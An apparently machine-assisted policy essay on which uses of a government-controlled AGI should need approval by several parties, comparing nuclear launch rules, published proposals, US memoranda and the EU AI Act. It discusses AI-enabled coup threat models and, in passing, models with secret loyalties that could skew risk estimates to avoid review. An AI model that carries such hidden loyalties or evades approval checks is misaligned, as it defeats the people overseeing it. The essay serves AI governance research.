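# Which uses of a state-controlled AGI should require multi-party approval?

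## What is multi-party approval, and why is an AGI harder to gate than a nuclear launch?

Multi-party approval is a rule that an action may go ahead only if several independent people or bodies consent to it. A company that requires two signatures on every large cheque uses a simple version. Writers on AI policy have begun to ask whether a government should accept a similar rule if it controls an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. Nobody could apply the rule to everything such a system does, because most of its work would be as ordinary as translating a letter or checking a tax return. Someone therefore has to write down the trigger, which is the condition that makes a request subject to multi-party approval, and much of the difficulty is in defining it.

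A state AGI project is one that a government, or a group of allied governments, owns, runs or commands. The idea has had official support in the United States, where the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI", according to *America's Superintelligence Project*, a Gladstone AI study (Harris and Harris, 2025). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had forecast in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that the leading AI companies would merge more or less voluntarily under US government leadership.

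The most valuable thing such a project would hold is the file containing its trained model's weights, the very large set of numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model or alter it. An approval rule that the project enforces on its own machines can't restrict a copy running somewhere else.

### Power without other people's consent

Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policy, and enough of the population to turn up for work. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could end this dependence. If AI systems can replace the soldiers and officials, a leader no longer needs their support. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could run millions or billions of copies of a model, each working every hour of the year, assuming that one copy needs about as much computation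 as a human brain.

In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president announces AI systems for the whole executive branch and demands that they put presidential directives first, with only minimal checks for legality. Officials resign and the press objects. The resignations would hamper an ordinary government, which needs people to do the work, but this president replaces the officials with loyal AI systems and continues.

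Leaders used to need the cooperation of people who were free to refuse, and multi-party approval would restore that dependence by making their consent a rule. How much this helps depends on how someone tries to take power. Forethought describes three routes: AI workers that obey one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access by a few people to powerful capabilities such as cyber offence or weapons design. The rule helps most directly with exclusive access, since it stops an official from using those capabilities alone. It does much less about secret loyalties, because a model could act on one without anyone filing a request. A rule that covers only requests, and not how people train the model, would miss that problem.

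Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might remove the safeguards on the way to seizing power. It replies that one person cannot remove all of them alone, and that some leaders will consider a power grab only if they see a clear opening. That seems right, and it means the rule can hinder a power grab and give warning of one. But a leader who already commands enough force could still ignore it.

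### What the second key does in a nuclear launch

Nuclear weapons seem like the natural precedent, because the United States already has a two-person rule for them. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* requires at least two certified people to be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a weapon. Each must know the task well enough to notice an incorrect or unauthorized act by the other. The rule is meant to ensure that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure", according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013). There is an exception for emergencies that immediately threaten people's safety or the security of the weapon, but the Air Force specifies that war-plan exercises do not count as emergencies.

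The launch itself follows the same principle. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, describes how the president normally picks a strike from a book of prepared options and proves his identity with a code on a card. A command centre then sends an encrypted message of about 150 characters, containing the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that authenticate the order and unlock the weapons. Crews of two officers check the message against codes from a safe and turn their keys together. Five crews share each squadron of 50 land-based missiles. If two crews vote to launch, the other three cannot prevent it, and nobody can recall the missiles afterwards.

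None of these officers has a vote on whether the country should use nuclear weapons. The president is "the sole authority" for that decision, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024). The Congressional Research Service says the president does not need the agreement of military leaders or Congress, and neither can overrule the order. Officers must not carry out an illegal order, but the Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

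The two-person rule therefore guards against rogue officers, thieves and mistakes by the crew, but it places no check on the president's own decision. The president's sole authority to order a launch also began partly as a restraint on subordinates. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, an explainer for the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that President Truman put it into practice at the end of the Second World War to limit what his generals could do.

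A rule that stops a leader from misusing an AGI has to bind the person at the top, so the closest nuclear parallel is a set of proposed reforms that the United States has not adopted. The Congressional Research Service lists several bills to limit the use of nuclear weapons before an enemy has used them. One would require the Secretary of Defense to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order when war has not been declared. Dumbacher thinks such legislation is unlikely to move forward, but the debate continues. In *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, Slovic and McDermott (2026) treated the war in Iran as a warning about what a president might order alone.

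The main argument for sole authority is that there may be too little time to consult anyone. A missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. After the military has identified the attack, the president might have less than ten minutes to decide. Even people who want to restrict sole authority accept that Congress couldn't convene that quickly, so the bills focus on first use, when there is time to ask Congress.

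Some insiders think an informal check already covers that case. General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if a president unexpectedly ordered a strike, officers would want to know why before acting. The political scientist Peter Feaver similarly told a Senate committee in 2017 that the president would need many people to cooperate, and that their questions would slow the process. Senator Ed Markey answered that the country should not trust generals to be a check on the president.

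Kehler and Feaver are reassured by the number of people between a nuclear order and the explosion. An AGI could carry out an order without most of those people. Harris and Harris worry that a single person at a computer console could launch cyberattacks that cripple a nation, or an automated persuasion campaign, "without anyone else signing off, or even knowing about it". A nuclear order has to pass through people who can question it, but an order to an AGI may not, unless someone builds in an approval step.

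### A short menu and an open prompt

Harris and Harris devote a chapter to the chain of command of a national AI project, and they interviewed specialists in nuclear deterrence to see which lessons might carry over. They write about superintelligence, meaning systems significantly more capable than humans at all tasks, but they want oversight to begin with the systems a project develops on the way there. Their central contrast is that the operator of a nuclear weapon decides roughly two things, where to aim and whether to launch, while the user of an AI system can request nearly anything by writing a prompt, an instruction in ordinary language.

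That description slightly simplifies the nuclear side. Knight-Boyle reports that a president who dislikes every option in the book can ask for a new one, and that planners can put together a small strike fairly quickly. But lawyers and planners review the new option before it reaches the president, just as lawyers check the standard options against the law of armed conflict during planning. This review is possible only because the list of options is short. Experts can examine every option on it in peacetime, without time pressure, so in a crisis the president chooses among options they have already examined. They can't examine in advance every sentence that a user might type to an AGI.

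Codes and keys are also less effective for an open-ended prompt than for a launch order. Harris and Harris ask what mechanisms of that kind a project should use, and how it should validate the prompts that people give to its most dangerous models. Validating a prompt could mean checking that it is authentic or checking what it would do. A code can establish that a prompt came from an authorized person and that nobody changed it on the way. That is nearly all the validation a launch order needs, since every field in the message has a fixed meaning and the crew knows exactly what will follow. But an authentic prompt from a properly authorized minister may still be the first step in rigging an election, and to find out, somebody has to read it and understand what the system will do with it.

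Harris and Harris ask how many people should have to sign off independently on major decisions, "and which decisions count as 'major'?" Setting a trigger for approval requires an answer, but they leave the question open. As a starting point, they suggest separating decisions that a few people may take in real time, such as narrowly defined moves in a cyber operation, from those that must go up to someone with more democratic accountability. They note that nuclear practice has its own version of this, in which some commanders hold launch authority in advance. They also warn that checks slow a project down, and that every extra person who must understand a decision might leak it.

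In a footnote to the chapter, Harris and Harris make a more definite proposal, that no member of the team should query a model alone if its powers of persuasion rate high enough. This applies the nuclear two-person rule to using a model. Unusually, the rule depends on what the model can do, regardless of what the user asks for, which makes it easy to apply. But it would require two people even for translating a letter, and two colleagues in the same office are far less independent than several separate bodies.

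An AGI is easier to gate than a missile in some ways. Few of its uses have to be decided within ten minutes, so approvers would often have hours or days. A project can also record every prompt and stop a long task halfway through, which nobody can do with a missile in flight. A good rule would use these advantages, but they only help with approving requests, and it is harder to tell which requests need approval at all. For nuclear weapons, that is almost always easy. People disagree fiercely about who should have a say over a launch, but everyone knows what a launch is. (First use is slightly harder to identify, since a false warning can make a first strike look like retaliation.) With an AGI, the line is hard to draw for at least three reasons.

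### Dual use, continuous action and accumulation

A dual-use task can serve both harmless and harmful ends. Forethought lists searching for legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards among the ways AI could help a would-be autocrat. A government lawyer who wants to repair those safeguards would ask for the same search, perhaps in the same words. Similarly, a team needs to find software flaws whether it plans to fix them or use them to break in. If the task itself triggers the approval requirement, the repair work will need approval along with the attack. A trigger based on purpose depends on what the user says the purpose is, and a user with something to hide will lie. Nuclear launches don't raise this problem because firing a nuclear missile is never a routine task.

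When an AGI acts continuously, there may be no clear moment at which to require approval. A nuclear launch happens at a set time, after an order, so the order is the natural point for approval. An AGI might instead work for months on an instruction to keep the country's networks secure, taking thousands of steps that no one foresaw at the start. In Forethought's scenario of the executive branch, it is hard to say whether the equivalent of the launch is the announcement, the first ministry switching over, or the departure of the last official who might have refused an order.

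Scale makes this worse. Suppose a project runs one million copies of its model, well below Forethought's estimate, and each copy finishes one task an hour, for a total of 24 million tasks a day. If the trigger sent only one in ten thousand of these to a panel, and the panel spent ten minutes on each, the project would need 50 panels working eight hours every day. Under that load, people start to approve requests without reading them.

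Harm from an AGI can accumulate through steps that are each harmless on their own. Over a year, a president's staff might ask an AGI to draw up shortlists for appointments, redesign reporting lines, review security contracts and rank agencies by how promptly they carry out instructions. Each request would look like ordinary management, but together they could leave nobody in an important post who is likely to refuse an order. A nuclear launch can't be assembled from small, permitted acts in this way. Someone might deliberately split a forbidden goal into tasks that each stay below every trigger for approval, but the harm can also accumulate without anyone intending it. Forethought expects that governments may automate simply to improve services and save money, and a leader with only those aims could still end up with a state that no longer needs anyone's consent.

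## What do published proposals put on the list?

Harris and Harris left open which decisions are major enough to need several signatures. Other writers have suggested partial answers, but most were working on a different problem, such as preventing a coup or sharing control of AI among allies. Nobody seems to have written a full list of what should require multi-party approval in a state AGI project. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* calls for a template for distributing power within such a project, because a government would probably design the project in a crisis and use whatever plan already existed.

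### Restrictions on what the system may do

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups has the longest list of uses, in a table of eight candidate rules. Under one rule, AI systems should not help anyone break the law. Under another, they should not help anyone get around the project's security or insert a secret loyalty into a model. A third bars government AI from serving partisan interests. Three more rules cover military uses. No single person should control enough AI forces to stage a coup, more than one AI project should supply the systems that help develop military AI, and a small group of officials should not pursue powerful weapons research without oversight from other government bodies. The last two rules are that people who defend critical systems should get strong cyber capabilities before anyone else, while several others monitor their work, and that many people, including legislators,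 should have access to AI that can give strategic advice.

Only the rule on control of military AI mentions approval by several people. Orders would either pass through several officials in the normal hierarchy or need the consent of several high-ranking ones, possibly with a judge able to veto. The rule on partisan use calls for "multi-stakeholder oversight" but doesn't specify whether the overseers could block anything. Elsewhere in the report, Forethought suggests regulators could require approval before certain dangerous developments or deployments, and contracts could let both the AI company and the government veto them.

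It makes sense that so few of the rules require approval. Nobody should insert a secret loyalty into a model, however many people consent, so a flat ban is better than an approval rule in that case. Approval suits things a state sometimes has to do, such as using force.

Forethought has "significant uncertainty" about which rules would work best. A model trained to follow the law would struggle when parties make contradictory claims about what the law is, as they probably would during a coup. Some steps towards a coup may not be illegal at all, so the list has to name them separately. Other misuse looks much like lobbying or becomes visible only over many sessions, so Forethought wants people to review logs of how officials use the system.

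Forethought also worries that overly cautious rules slow everyone down, which gives a leader who wants to remove them a respectable reason to do so. A list that includes uses that need no approval may therefore be removed before it can stop the uses that do need it.

A much shorter list came out of a dispute between Google and the Pentagon. In 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to supply their models for "all lawful use". A safety researcher at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, later recounted in Transformer thinking that the company was unlikely to take a stand on its own and drafting a framework of red lines for its government contracts. Google signed a contract without such limits, and the researcher resigned, according to OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026).

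The framework has two standards. One requires human control over each decision to use force against a target. The other forbids using bulk data to build profiles of people not already identified as subjects of an investigation. A contract that plausibly touches either standard goes to a seven-member review body before anyone signs it, and a single member from AI research can decide that a contract meets this test. The contract goes ahead unless the body objects, normally within ten business days. Contracts for translation, logistics or maintenance can start at once, with a check within three weeks.

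This is partly a bargaining choice, since most contracts would never have to wait for a review. The tradeoff is that the framework doesn't cover elections, training new models, or acquiring money and computing power. It also doesn't count a cyber operation as force unless it could foreseeably hurt someone. Some customers may want to run a model on machines cut off from the company's monitoring, where they might obtain the weights. They would receive only a cut-down model for tasks outside both standards.

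The review body cannot block a contract, because the company's chief scientist or chief executive can overrule it by giving a written explanation. The AI staff learn from an annual report how often this has happened. This disclosure puts some pressure on a company whose researchers might object or leave. It would put much less on a state AGI project, which could classify the report and give the objectors' work to AI systems.

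The body's one binding power is that nobody may remove or change the systems that monitor use without its approval. Other proposals include similar controls for models without safeguards. Forethought suggests requiring several people's permission for access to a model without guardrails (the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests). *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) recommends that the US government adopt public rules for how its models behave, give as few people as possible access to any model from which it has removed those rules, and audit such removals.

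These triggers apply when someone weakens a safeguard for any reason. A project can detect that without judging anyone's purpose, so the triggers seem like good candidates for any list. They would catch preparation for many kinds of abuse, but not abuse by an official who finds the existing safeguards loose enough already.

A contract is also a large unit to review, since one signature may cover thousands of later requests. The framework partly addresses this by reviewing each agency that a contract serves as a separate deployment. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which applies voting theory to the control of AI, goes further and calls for a separate authorization for each use case, because people often put AI systems to new uses.

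*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) proposes legally protected vetoes over the transfer and deployment of AI, but not over research or publication. Reviewers could use a veto when there is a credible risk of militarization, surveillance misuse or breaches of international law. Unlike the contract framework's review body, they could stop a deployment. But militarization is a very broad trigger for a government that already runs an army. It could cover missile defence and supply planning, which the contract framework exempts, as well as autonomous weapons.

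### Approval to train, deploy and release

Other proposals are mainly about whether anyone should build or run a model at all, and contain little about particular uses. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) argues that if the US government takes direct control of AGI development, Congress should create a civilian-led Board of technical experts with binding authority over the project's key safety decisions.

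The Board would vote at four checkpoints: before the main training run, after it, before the project uses the model internally, and whenever someone wants to give the model access to more systems, data or computing power. At each checkpoint, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the next step is safe. A supermajority of the Board must then agree. A simple majority is enough for lower-risk decisions that the Board can reverse, such as approving a new test or changing what teams must report.

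Stopping a training run would take much less agreement than starting one. The president or any member of the technical staff could halt a run, but the Board would have the final say on whether to resume it. If the team couldn't make a convincing safety case, the project would wait. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks such cases may be impossible to make for very advanced models before they are trained, so she considers pauses likely. Making it easier to stop than to start would also suit many other uses that need approval, because outside an emergency a delay usually does less damage than a mistaken approval.

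But the Board would have no say over how the government uses the finished system for strategic purposes. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the Board to technical safety, as far as possible, because a Board with binding authority over the project's most powerful model might itself concentrate power. The wider policy establishment and a Geopolitics Division within the project would make the strategic decisions.

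She concedes that the line is blurred. If the project wanted to use a model for forecasting, the Board could check whether the model makes things up, but it would be badly placed to judge how an adversary might react to American forecasting. She also says her paper does not cover the wider risk that a government AGI project would concentrate power.

Hastings-Woodhouse's worry about the Board is fair, but a body that can only refuse has far less power than one that can give orders. The Board could not turn the AGI against anyone, though it could delay something the government urgently needs or trade its consent for favours. Technical experts would also be an odd choice to judge a military operation. These are good reasons to send strategic uses to different reviewers, but not to have no reviewers. Under her plan, once the Board has approved a model, a president could use it against political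 opponents without another vote, as long as the task needed no new permissions. The Board can already approve internal use for some purposes and not others. The purposes she has in mind are kinds of research, but extending this power to other uses would be a small change and would close part of that gap.

Allied governments could review strategic uses. William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) proposes an organisation modelled on Intelsat, which several governments founded to run communications satellites. Nine countries would found it, and the United States would hold 52% of the votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. These decisions include which company builds the AI, what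 constraints go into the model spec (the document that describes how the model should behave), when to deploy a model and when to release its weights. Members would also need the organisation's approval for any very large training run of their own.

The requirement for two-thirds of the votes may be weaker than it looks. Votes follow shares in the organisation, but only countries can vote, and companies may buy some of the 23% of shares that MacAskill sets aside for later members. If companies bought all of that 23%, and the other 77% carried all the votes, the United States would hold 52/77 of them, or about 67.5%, which is just over two-thirds. Only the need for six founders to agree would then restrain it, and the draft treaty at the end of the proposal leaves that condition out. MacAskill warns that the specifics are almost certainly off, and the omission may be a slip. Still, if a government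 copied the treaty as written, the United States could end up able to pass decisions alone.

His physical safeguards are stronger. If the technology allows it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and decrypting them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to switches that shut down the data centres. However, the founders would vote on whether to deploy a model, not on each member's individual uses of it. The plan promises cooperating countries that nobody will use the AI to violate their sovereignty, but it doesn't assign anyone to check requests against that promise beforehand.

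Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, doubts that an allied project would decide by vote. Consensus, one vote per country and votes weighted by money could all lead to deadlock or leave the United States outvoted. Belfield thinks the US government would more likely notify and consult its partners, then decide itself. The partners could still object or leave, and Belfield expects this to keep the project roughly within what most of them would accept. But leaving is a weak threat once the project has trained its model, because the computing clusters would be in the United States and an ally that left could not take the capability away from those who stayed.

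Belfield describes a veto, but it applies to training. Under a separate agreement on AI chips, the chips for a large training run would start working only after every party had approved the job with a cryptographic signature, which is "akin to distributing a veto". Training suits this kind of control because it uses many chips for months and has a definite start. A request to list dissidents would need very little computing power and would be indistinguishable from any other job at the chip level.

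### What governments have adopted

No government appears to have adopted any of these lists. In the United States, the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies have mostly moved away from such lists. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted terms similar to Google's, Fortune (2026) reported, while Anthropic refused and the Pentagon ordered its contractors to stop using the company's products. But according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, whereas Google agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks. A contract that allows any lawful use has, in effect, no list of its own and relies on existing law, most of which legislators wrote for a state that needed people to do its work.

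The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, contains the closest thing to an official list. It forbids national security agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". Commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance, and the memorandum requires no second approver for any of these uses. The surveillance rule adds little, because an agency with legal authority for a programme already satisfies it. The memorandum also rescinds its Biden-era predecessor, NSM-25. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says NSM-25 slowed adoption with "ideological mandates".

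The memorandum does contain an approval requirement, but its purpose is to keep the systems running. Agencies must make sure that no company can block the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, and that no company can disable or materially change one without the government's knowledge and approval. Forethought suggests nearly the opposite, that contracts should also give the company a veto. The government has a point, since a company that can switch off a weapon in wartime has a power that no voter gave it, but this objection doesn't apply to approval by a court or a committee of Congress.

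Congress could write such a rule, though Axios reported in April 2026 that it had stalled on safeguards for military AI. Forethought's policy post points out that only a Department of Defense directive governs autonomous weapons, and that the government could rescind it at any time. It adds that no specific rules cover general-purpose AI in the military, even though such systems could eventually command whole battalions. It also suggests, among other measures, requiring multi-party approval for autonomous weapons, to make it harder for a leader to use them against domestic opponents. The June memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, partly to ensure respect for the chain of command.

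### Where the lists overlap

The proposals agree most about training and deployment. Four of the five in the table below would require approval for at least some training runs or dangerous developments, and all five include some review or consultation before deployment. They put far fewer checks on force and surveillance, although both are prominent in public debate. Only Forethought's coup report would let several people block an order to use force. Only the contract framework has a review specifically for surveillance, and company leaders can overrule that review.

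The largest gaps in the published proposals are elections and resources. One proposal has a rule on partisan use, and one requires a vote before a model gets more computing power. None requires multi-party approval for an AGI to earn money or gain influence over people.

Hastings-Woodhouse and Belfield don't discuss elections partly because they were writing mainly about safety and international security, so the omission doesn't mean they think such uses are harmless. The well-covered categories also have a clear moment to ask for approval, such as the start of a training run or the signing of a contract, while political advice and the gradual build-up of wealth do not.

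In the table, "none" means that a proposal has no specific ban or review for that category.

| Category | Forethought (coups) | Hastings-Woodhouse | Google contract framework | Forethought (MacAskill) | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of force | Several officials approve | None | Advisory review | Promise to respect sovereignty | None |
| Domestic surveillance | Ban if unlawful | None | Advisory review | None | None |
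| Elections and partisan use | Ban | None | None | None | None |
| Training new models | Approval suggested for dangerous work | Board vote | None | Approval for members' large runs | Every party approves |
| Deployment and new permissions | Approval or veto suggested | Board vote | Advisory review if it touches force or profiling | Two-thirds vote | Consultation |
| Copying or releasing weights | Access controls | None | Cut-down models only | Two-thirds vote | Monitoring of licensed copies |
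| Gaining money, computing power or influence | None | Board vote, for computing power only | None | None | None |

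## Should triggers name kinds of use or measure effects?

The simplest trigger is a list of use categories. Whoever screens a request checks what kind of task it is, so choosing targets for a strike might need approval while translating a letter does not. With an effect threshold, the screener instead estimates how large the consequences could be, whatever the task, and compares the estimate with a limit, such as a number of deaths, people affected or dollars moved. The limit can be lower for irreversible effects.

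Most of the published proposals name kinds of use, but the Google contract framework has a small effect threshold for cyber operations, based on whether they could hurt someone.

The United States and the European Union have each written a long list of sensitive AI uses. Neither requires multi-party approval for most of the uses on its list, but they made opposite choices about unforeseen uses.

### The American list

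The American list came from NSM-25, the Biden administration's national security memorandum of October 2024. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) banned nine uses outright. For example, it barred agencies from using AI to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, and from removing humans from decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

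A separate list contained "high-impact" uses, such as labelling someone a suspected terrorist or running malware that could spread by itself. Agencies could proceed with these after assessing the risks, testing the system in realistic conditions and arranging human oversight. They also needed a process for senior leaders to approve the riskiest uses, but those leaders belonged to the same chain of command as the people requesting approval.

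The high-impact list was deliberately incomplete. It gave examples of a broader definition, which covered any AI output used as a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to, among other things, national security, democratic values, civil rights or safety. Agencies had to check every existing or planned use against this definition. Department heads also had to add categories as needed and publish any that weren't in classified annexes.

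The framework could therefore cover an unforeseen use from the first day, if someone recognized the risk. But the agency that wanted to use the AI made that judgement, and the definition set no threshold for a significant risk. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive safeguards for a particular application for up to a year, and renew the waiver. One permitted reason was that a safeguard would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

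The framework is almost certainly no longer in force. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026), rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". It didn't name the framework, but officials had written the framework to carry out NSM-25. A new president could drop the list without Congress because Congress had never made it law.

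The memorandum ordered a replacement policy within 90 days, by early September, but none appears to be public. The new policy is supposed to resemble the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. Those rules have their own high-impact category, so some version of the list may return. For now there are only the brief bans in the memorandum. The privacy group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

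### The European list

The EU's AI Act is legislation, so no single leader can cancel its list of high-risk uses. The list covers eight areas, including critical infrastructure, law enforcement, and justice and democratic processes. Suppliers must show that they have dealt with the risks of listed systems and that the systems work accurately. The Act comes closest to multi-party approval for one listed use, identifying people at a distance from their faces or other biometric data. At least two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and some police searches also need authorization from a court or similar authority. An amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Act doesn't cover systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national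 security purposes, so it would not apply to much of what a state AGI project does.

Unlike the American list, the European one is exhaustive. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that only a formal amendment can change it. The Commission must review the list every year and can add uses itself, but only within the eight existing areas. Until the list is amended, it omits any use that wasn't foreseen, however harmful that use turns out to be.

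The Act's separate list of banned practices shows how long a gap can last. When the Act came into force in August 2024, it did not specifically ban AI tools that make fake nude images of real people. These tools spread, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban, citing "an urgent need for an explicit regulatory prohibition". The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. A government with an AGI could do a great deal in the 28 months between the Act coming into force and the ban taking effect.

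General-purpose systems cause a different problem, because the Act classifies whole systems. If a supplier presents a system as suitable for almost anything, the European Commission will treat it as high-risk unless the supplier clearly and consistently rules out the high-risk uses. That makes sense for a product that a company has to test before selling. It would be useless for approving requests to an AGI, because every request would have the same label, so the trigger has to classify each request instead.

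The Act also exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk. This sounds like an effect threshold, but it works more like another list of categories. A supplier can claim the exemption if its system only does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves work that a human has already finished;
- looks for patterns in past decisions, without replacing human judgement;
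- prepares material for an assessment.

The European Commission's draft guidelines exempt some systems without a separate test of how much harm they could do. A system that sorts visa documents into fixed folders can qualify, but one that labels them "useful" or "less useful" cannot. The guidelines also exempt a system that helps decide where to place firefighters and flood defences before an emergency, because human analysts and a commander confirm the decision, even though an error could kill many people. This approach is easier to apply than measuring effects, because a reviewer can usually see whether a system ranks documents but can't know how many people its rankings will hurt.

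Suppliers decide for themselves whether their systems are exempt, which is a weakness. But they must record their reasons and register each exempt system in an EU database, and authorities can fine a supplier that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules. The 2026 amendment simplified registration but kept the requirement. A state AGI project could similarly log every request it exempts, so that people outside the project can look for mistakes.

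### Estimating the effect of a request

The simplest effect threshold multiplies the probability of a harm, p, by its size, H, and requires approval if the result is above a limit, L:

p × H > L

If a request could cause several harms, the screener multiplies the probability of each by its size and adds the results. Suppose the limit is one expected death, and a proposed cyber operation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a blackout that would kill 5,000 people. The expected number of deaths is five, so the operation needs approval. But if the planners put the chance at 1 in 10,000, the expected number is 0.5 and they can go ahead without approval. If nobody has tried such an operation before, they may have no reliable way to tell which probability is right.

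The size of the harm is hard to estimate too. Deaths and dollars need either separate limits or an exchange rate between them. Loss of political freedom has no agreed unit, although researchers have proposed formal measures of power. For training runs, regulators can avoid the problem by measuring computing power, but computing power is an input and a poor guide to what a finished model will do for a particular official.

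Deliberate abuse is also a problem for the formula, which treats harm as a matter of chance. An official who plans to use a list of names to arrest opponents knows that harm is almost certain. Everyone else has to estimate the probability, and the official has an incentive to keep that estimate low.

One solution is to drop the probability and ask only whether the worst reasonably foreseeable effect is above the limit. This is harder to manipulate, since the official can't avoid review by claiming good intentions. However, people can imagine almost any request leading to disaster, so they would still argue about what is reasonably foreseeable.

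Measuring the actual effect is more accurate but often comes too late to prevent harm. Someone can count the people a faulty system wrongly investigated only after the investigations have happened. If an official uses the system to take power, the people who would have measured the effect may lose their jobs before they can do it.

Measurement is more useful while a long task is still running. A project could automatically pause an AGI once its work has affected, say, 10,000 people, and ask for approval before the AGI continues. This would work for harm that builds up gradually and leaves records, but not for a single cyberattack that does all its damage in a minute.

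Someone also has to produce the estimate. Under the 2024 American framework, the agency assessed the risks itself and needed an independent evaluation only where practicable. Independent staff would be more trustworthy, but they could examine only a tiny fraction of requests. The AGI could produce an estimate for each request in seconds. But the government that wants permission also controls the AGI, and a model with a secret loyalty could give low estimates for the requests that matter most.

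### Kaplow on rules and standards

Lawyers have long argued about how much a law should decide in advance. *Rules versus Standards*, a 1992 article by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, defines a rule as a law whose content legislators settle before people act, and a standard as one whose content a judge settles afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, while a ban on excessive speed is a standard.

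Kaplow argued that a rule takes more effort to write than a standard, because someone has to study the problem in advance, but a standard takes more effort to apply, because the people it governs, their lawyers and the courts have to work out what it means in each case. Rules therefore tend to take less effort overall when a situation comes up often. If it is rare, writing a detailed rule for it may be wasted effort.

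Suppose, for illustration, that a precise category of AGI use takes 2,000 more hours to write than a general test of effects. Checking a request against the category takes one minute, while estimating its effects properly takes five hours. The category then saves almost five hours per request, so it makes up for the extra writing time after about 400 requests. A busy AGI project might receive that many requests of a common type within minutes. For a use that comes up once in ten years, the category would never save enough time to justify writing it, even if someone had thought of the use in advance.

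Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards only roughly matches the choice between categories and effects. A vague category such as "militarization" is a standard, because someone must decide later what it covers. A numerical limit on effects looks like a rule, but applying it requires a new estimate each time, so it has most of the drawbacks of a standard.

AI could also weaken the argument that a general test is expensive to apply, since a model may be able to estimate effects in a second for almost nothing. The reason to prefer categories would then be that they are easier to check. An outsider can confirm fairly quickly that a request is for a list of protesters, but checking a model's forecast may take as much work as making one.

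### Reordering every tax audit

Categories and thresholds can lead to opposite decisions on the same request. Suppose a country's tax office audits 400,000 of its 40 million taxpayers each year. The finance minister asks the AGI to reorder all the audits so that inspectors start with the returns likely to bring in the most money.

This may be a sensible request, and one many tax offices would like to make. It could also become a way to punish the government's critics. If the ranking gives some weight to donations to certain charities, inspectors might audit far more critics than before, though each audit would still look routine.

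The European list probably wouldn't cover the request. The European Commission says the administrative work of tax authorities doesn't count as high-risk under law enforcement, and none of the other seven areas obviously fits. That would change if the system looked for tax crimes.

The 2024 American framework applied only to national security systems. Even if it had applied to this system, its ban on targeting people based *solely* on their exercise of protected rights would have missed this ranking, which would also use their income. The framework's general definition might have covered the request as a risk to civil rights, if an official had noticed the danger.

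Now suppose there is no list, and approval is required for any use that affects more than one million people. The request exceeds that limit if we count all 40 million taxpayers, who each get a new place in the queue, but not if we count only those who will face an audit they would otherwise have avoided, who number at most 400,000 a year. Weighting by probability makes the number smaller still. If there is a 5% chance that the ranking is biased, and a biased ranking would lead to 100,000 unfair audits, the expected number is 5,000.

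The people who write the threshold therefore have to decide in advance who counts as affected. The broad count seems better in this case, because the danger comes from one official controlling the whole queue. But it would also include a request to translate a health leaflet for every household, which affects millions of people and which nobody thinks should go to a panel.

It might be better to count only people whom the state could treat differently because of the AGI's output. That would include the audits and exclude the leaflet. But someone would have to decide which outputs affect how the state treats people, so the threshold would again depend partly on a category.

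Alternatively, someone could add a category for choosing whom the state will audit, inspect or investigate. That would easily cover this case, but only because someone has already thought of it.

### Combining a list with a threshold

A project can combine the designs in two main ways. It can add a catch-all, so that a request needs approval if it is in a listed category or its effect is above a limit. Or it can exempt small effects, so that a request needs approval only if it meets both conditions. The American framework resembled a list with a catch-all, although it never set a numerical limit. The European Act has a list with an exemption, but the exemption depends mostly on the type of task.

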